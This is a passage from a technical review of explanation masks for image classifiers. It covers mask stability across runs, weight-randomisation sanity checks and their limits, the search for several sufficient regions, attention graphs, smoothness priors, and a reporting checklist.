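| GoogLeNet | 0.74 | 0.24 ± 0.15 | 0.53 ± 0.04 |
| GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | 0.96 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.40 ± 0.02 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.72 | 0.27 ± 0.19 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |
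| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.95 | 0.29 ± 0.09 | 0.43 ± 0.02 |

This supports the idea that steadier gradients produce steadier masks. LIME and the sliding patch, which don't use gradients, showed no consistent benefit from adversarial training. But a stable mask for an adversarially trained network doesn't help explain the ordinary network. The training also reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.6% to 56.3%.

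Averaging over many pictures hides most of this instability. If ResNet-50's insertion score varies by 0.056 between runs on each picture, and these variations are independent across pictures, the average over 1,735 pictures varies by 0.056/√1,735, or about 0.001. A paper can therefore report a precise average for a method whose individual masks are unreliable.

The seed experiment started from random masks instead of the fitted disc that Fong and Vedaldi normally use. They had already found that random starts worked less well, so the default method is probably more repeatable than the table suggests. Bansal and colleagues argue that the disc biases the search towards objects in the middle of the picture, which would make the masks repeatable for the wrong reason.

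Their patch experiment gives some idea of what kernel width might do, although they did not test max-convolution masks. They placed a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels produced a blank map, because covering so little of the ball hardly affected the classifier. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the marked area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball. With a smooth mask, it would be sensible to try at least one narrower and one wider kernel, and to trust only the conclusions that hold at every width. For example, the conclusion that the network uses the dog's head may hold even if the outline moves by 20 pixels.

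### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test of whether a map depends on what the network has learned:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until every weight is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

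A second version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but guided backpropagation barely changed even when the whole network was random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

Looking at the maps is not enough to judge the result. Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers and recomputed the Integrated Gradients map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird. The signs of the values changed so much that their rank correlation with the original map was close to zero, but the picture's own structure, including the bird's outline, was still visible.

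Fong and colleagues ran the test on their 2019 masks, using the hybrid game and randomising VGG16 from its last layer to its first. The masks changed considerably. They show this in example pictures, without similarity scores.

Passing the test is necessary in the sense that a mask which stays the same when every learned weight is gone cannot describe what the network learned. It is not sufficient, because useless maps pass too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that one factor of SSIM is

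(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, σ_AB is about 0 and so is the whole factor. Pure noise therefore gets nearly the best possible result.

Comparing masks from a trained network with masks from a randomised one is informative only if we also measure how much the mask varies between runs. If two runs on the trained network disagree, a run on the randomised network will disagree with them too, whether or not the mask depends on the weights. If runs on the trained network have an average IoU of 0.7 with one another and 0.05 with runs on the randomised network, the mask does depend on the weights. If the figures are 0.1 and 0.05, the test shows very little. The test also cannot detect explanation artefacts, because a pattern tailored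 to one set of weights will almost certainly change when the weights do.

A faithful map can also change less than expected. Randomising only the later layers leaves the early ones intact. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no later layer can, so a faithful map must leave that patch unmarked before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, such as ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues found that the class scores stayed strongly correlated after they randomised a single layer, so the explanation should stay similar too. Guided backpropagation, which fails the weight test, outperformed plain gradients in their blur-based removal test. Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight test should not be used to rank methods.

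*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) follows this advice and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic, randomising the last three layers of VGG16. After randomisation, one method's maps still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. This is a warning sign, but an ambiguous one, because VGG16's convolutional layers were still intact. Randomising the whole network at once, or randomising layers from the input onwards, avoids this ambiguity. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists both as established versions of the test.

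### Restarting the search and forcing masks apart

Byra and Skibbe trained their coordinate network, which computes a mask from pixel positions, five times for each picture with different starting weights. For some pictures, the runs produced plausible masks that did not overlap. Averaging such masks would be misleading because the result could cover several regions, each of which was enough on its own.

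Restarting finds alternatives only by luck, so they also developed a procedure that forces new masks away from the old ones:

1. Compute a first mask in the usual way.
2. Add up all the masks so far and cap the total at 1.
3. Train a new network from scratch, with an extra penalty for overlapping that total.
4. Save the new mask and return to step 2.

The penalty uses the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The score is 0 when the masks don't overlap and 1 when they are identical. For a fixed mask size, the penalty for repeating an earlier mask becomes weaker in later rounds. If every mask covers 10% of the picture, a second mask that repeats the first has a Dice score of 2 × 10/(10 + 10) = 1. A third mask that repeats one of two non-overlapping earlier masks has a score of 2 × 10/(10 + 20) = 0.67.

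Average precision fell from 0.68 in the first round to 0.42 in the second and 0.30 in the third, and the share of masks with at least half their area on the object fell from 72% to 24% over the three rounds. Choosing the most precise of the three masks for each picture gave an average precision of 0.73, so for some pictures a later mask was more precise than the first.

For the boat image whose later masks marked water and sky, the fifth mask covered parts of both. Byra and Skibbe suggest that the network may compare the two. The mask also fits a simpler explanation, that each region alone adds some evidence for "boat". Removing the water and the sky separately from the fifth mask would help distinguish these possibilities.

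The search always returns a mask, because the area loss makes it fill the target area even when all the useful evidence is excluded. Precision does not show whether a later mask is sufficient, so each new mask needs the same threshold test as the first. The search should stop when several restarts in a row fail that test.

### Showing several regions in one graph

With several sufficient regions, a single heat map is no longer a good way to present the result. Shitole and colleagues use a structured attention graph, which shows the regions separately and what happens as each one loses pieces. They build it from the patch combinations that their beam search finds on a 7 by 7 grid:

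1. Collect combinations that keep at least 90% of the original confidence.
2. Choose three that share as few patches as possible, and put them at the top of the graph.
3. Below each one, draw every version with one patch removed, along with the classifier's confidence.
4. Keep removing patches, but stop along any branch where the confidence is below 40%.

A large drop between two connected pictures means the missing patch was important in that combination. The graph can therefore show "the head and the wing, or the head and the tail", whereas a heat map would highlight all three.

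It is unclear how often pictures have several separate explanations, because Shitole and colleagues report conflicting figures. For the widest search, they report an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per picture and give two as the most common number, but also report that 79% of pictures had exactly one. When regions may share one patch, they report an average of 4.51, but again only one region for 59% of pictures. Wider searches found more regions, so the counts are probably underestimates. The counts also depend on the fill. The main experiments used black, and small regions were sufficient for more pictures when blur was used instead.

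They tested the graphs on 60 students, each of whom saw ten pictures with one kind of explanation. For each picture, the students predicted which of two partly covered versions the classifier would recognise with more confidence. Those with graphs got 8.6 out of 10 right on average, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS heat maps and 5.3 for Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 5. The graph group also had a feature that highlighted the parts of the graph relevant to each answer. In a follow-up with 40 more students, removing either this feature or the graph lowered the scores significantly, though the graph alone still beat the heat maps.

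The task suits the graphs because it asks about combinations of patches, and the graphs show the classifier's confidence for such combinations. Still, Fong and Vedaldi wanted explanations to predict the output on edited pictures, and the heat maps barely helped with that. The graphs take longer to read, and the study did not test whether they help people notice mistakes.

### Whether smoothness removes solutions or hides them

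The effect of a smoothness prior depends on what the alternative solutions are. Suppose that any 50 of the 400 pixels on one seal's face would be enough to keep the class score high. There are about 10^64 such sets of pixels, and nearly all of them are versions of the same answer. Requiring the mask to be smooth reduces them to a few slightly different patches over the face, without losing anything useful.

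Requiring a smooth mask does not rule out the second seal's face as a separate answer. A mask over either face is equally smooth, so the starting point and small differences in score decide which one the search returns. The extremal guarantee does not rule out the other face either, because it concerns only smaller masks, not other masks of the same size. The smooth family also excludes scattered sets of pixels without testing them, so the mask cannot reveal any that are also sufficient for the classifier.

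Smoothness can also make runs appear to agree more than they do. In TorchRay, neighbouring grid parameters are 7 pixels apart, and each one fully keeps a disc 21 pixels wide. If two masks use one parameter each, and those parameters are neighbours, the masks share no parameter but their discs have an IoU of 0.41. Bansal and colleagues found a related effect when smoothing gradients. As they averaged over more noisy copies of the image, the SmoothGrad maps of ordinary networks became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradient maps of adversarially trained networks. The networks had not changed, so the extra similarity came from the smoothing. A fair measure of agreement compares the IoU between runs with the IoU between random masks of the same family and area.

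The evidence suggests that smoothness is neither enough for repeatable masks nor required for them. The 2017 masks used a coarse grid and a total variation penalty but still varied between random starts. Trędowicz and colleagues use no smoothness penalty and report masks that are stable across random starts, perhaps because they shift and recolour the edited picture during the search. These methods differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. A better test would run one method with several kernel widths and many starting points, and count the separate regions that reach the threshold.

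A mask can also be repeatable simply because the search always starts from the same place. TorchRay initialises every parameter to 1, so changing the random seed does not change the starting point. Users who want to look for alternative masks have to randomise the starting parameters themselves or add an overlap penalty.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a heat map published without stating them is underdetermined. They propose a ten-item checklist, which is not an agreed standard. It covers the question (the model, the output, the features and the reference), the method (how it defines missing features, how it samples or searches, its mathematical guarantees and its random seeds) and the evidence (a randomisation check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses).

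They wrote the checklist for methods that divide a score among features, so it has no separate entries for kernel width or for the threshold that selects a mask. Adapted to smooth masks, it could look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier and output | ResNet-50, class score for "boat" |
| Game | Preservation |
| Mask family | Max-convolution, soft maximum with 1/T = 20 |
| Kernel width and grid step | 21 and 7 pixels, on a picture of 224 by 224 |
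| Reference content | Blur, up to 20 pixels wide |
| Area | 5, 10, 20 and 40% tried, 10% shown, measured on the final mask |
| Threshold | Full score of the unedited picture |
| Search and seeds | 800 steps, five random starts, seeds 0 to 4 |
| Display | No extra blur, mask values cut off at 0.5 |
| Agreement between runs | Average IoU, next to that of random masks from the same family |
| Separate regions | Number that reached the threshold, all shown |
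| Weight randomisation | IoU with masks for the fully randomised network |
| Faithfulness | Insertion and deletion scores with blur and with the average colour |

When two published masks disagree, these entries are the first thing to compare. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both methods explain the same output, at the same level of detail and with the same reference, and then measuring the error in each search. A blur-filled mask for the class score and a grey-filled mask for the probability explain different outputs with different references, so they can differ even if both searches worked perfectly. If the same search gives different masks in two runs with identical settings, the search is unstable or the picture has more than one valid mask. Testing both masks against the threshold helps to tell which. If both pass and they barely overlap, the caption should say that the picture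 has at least two sufficient regions.
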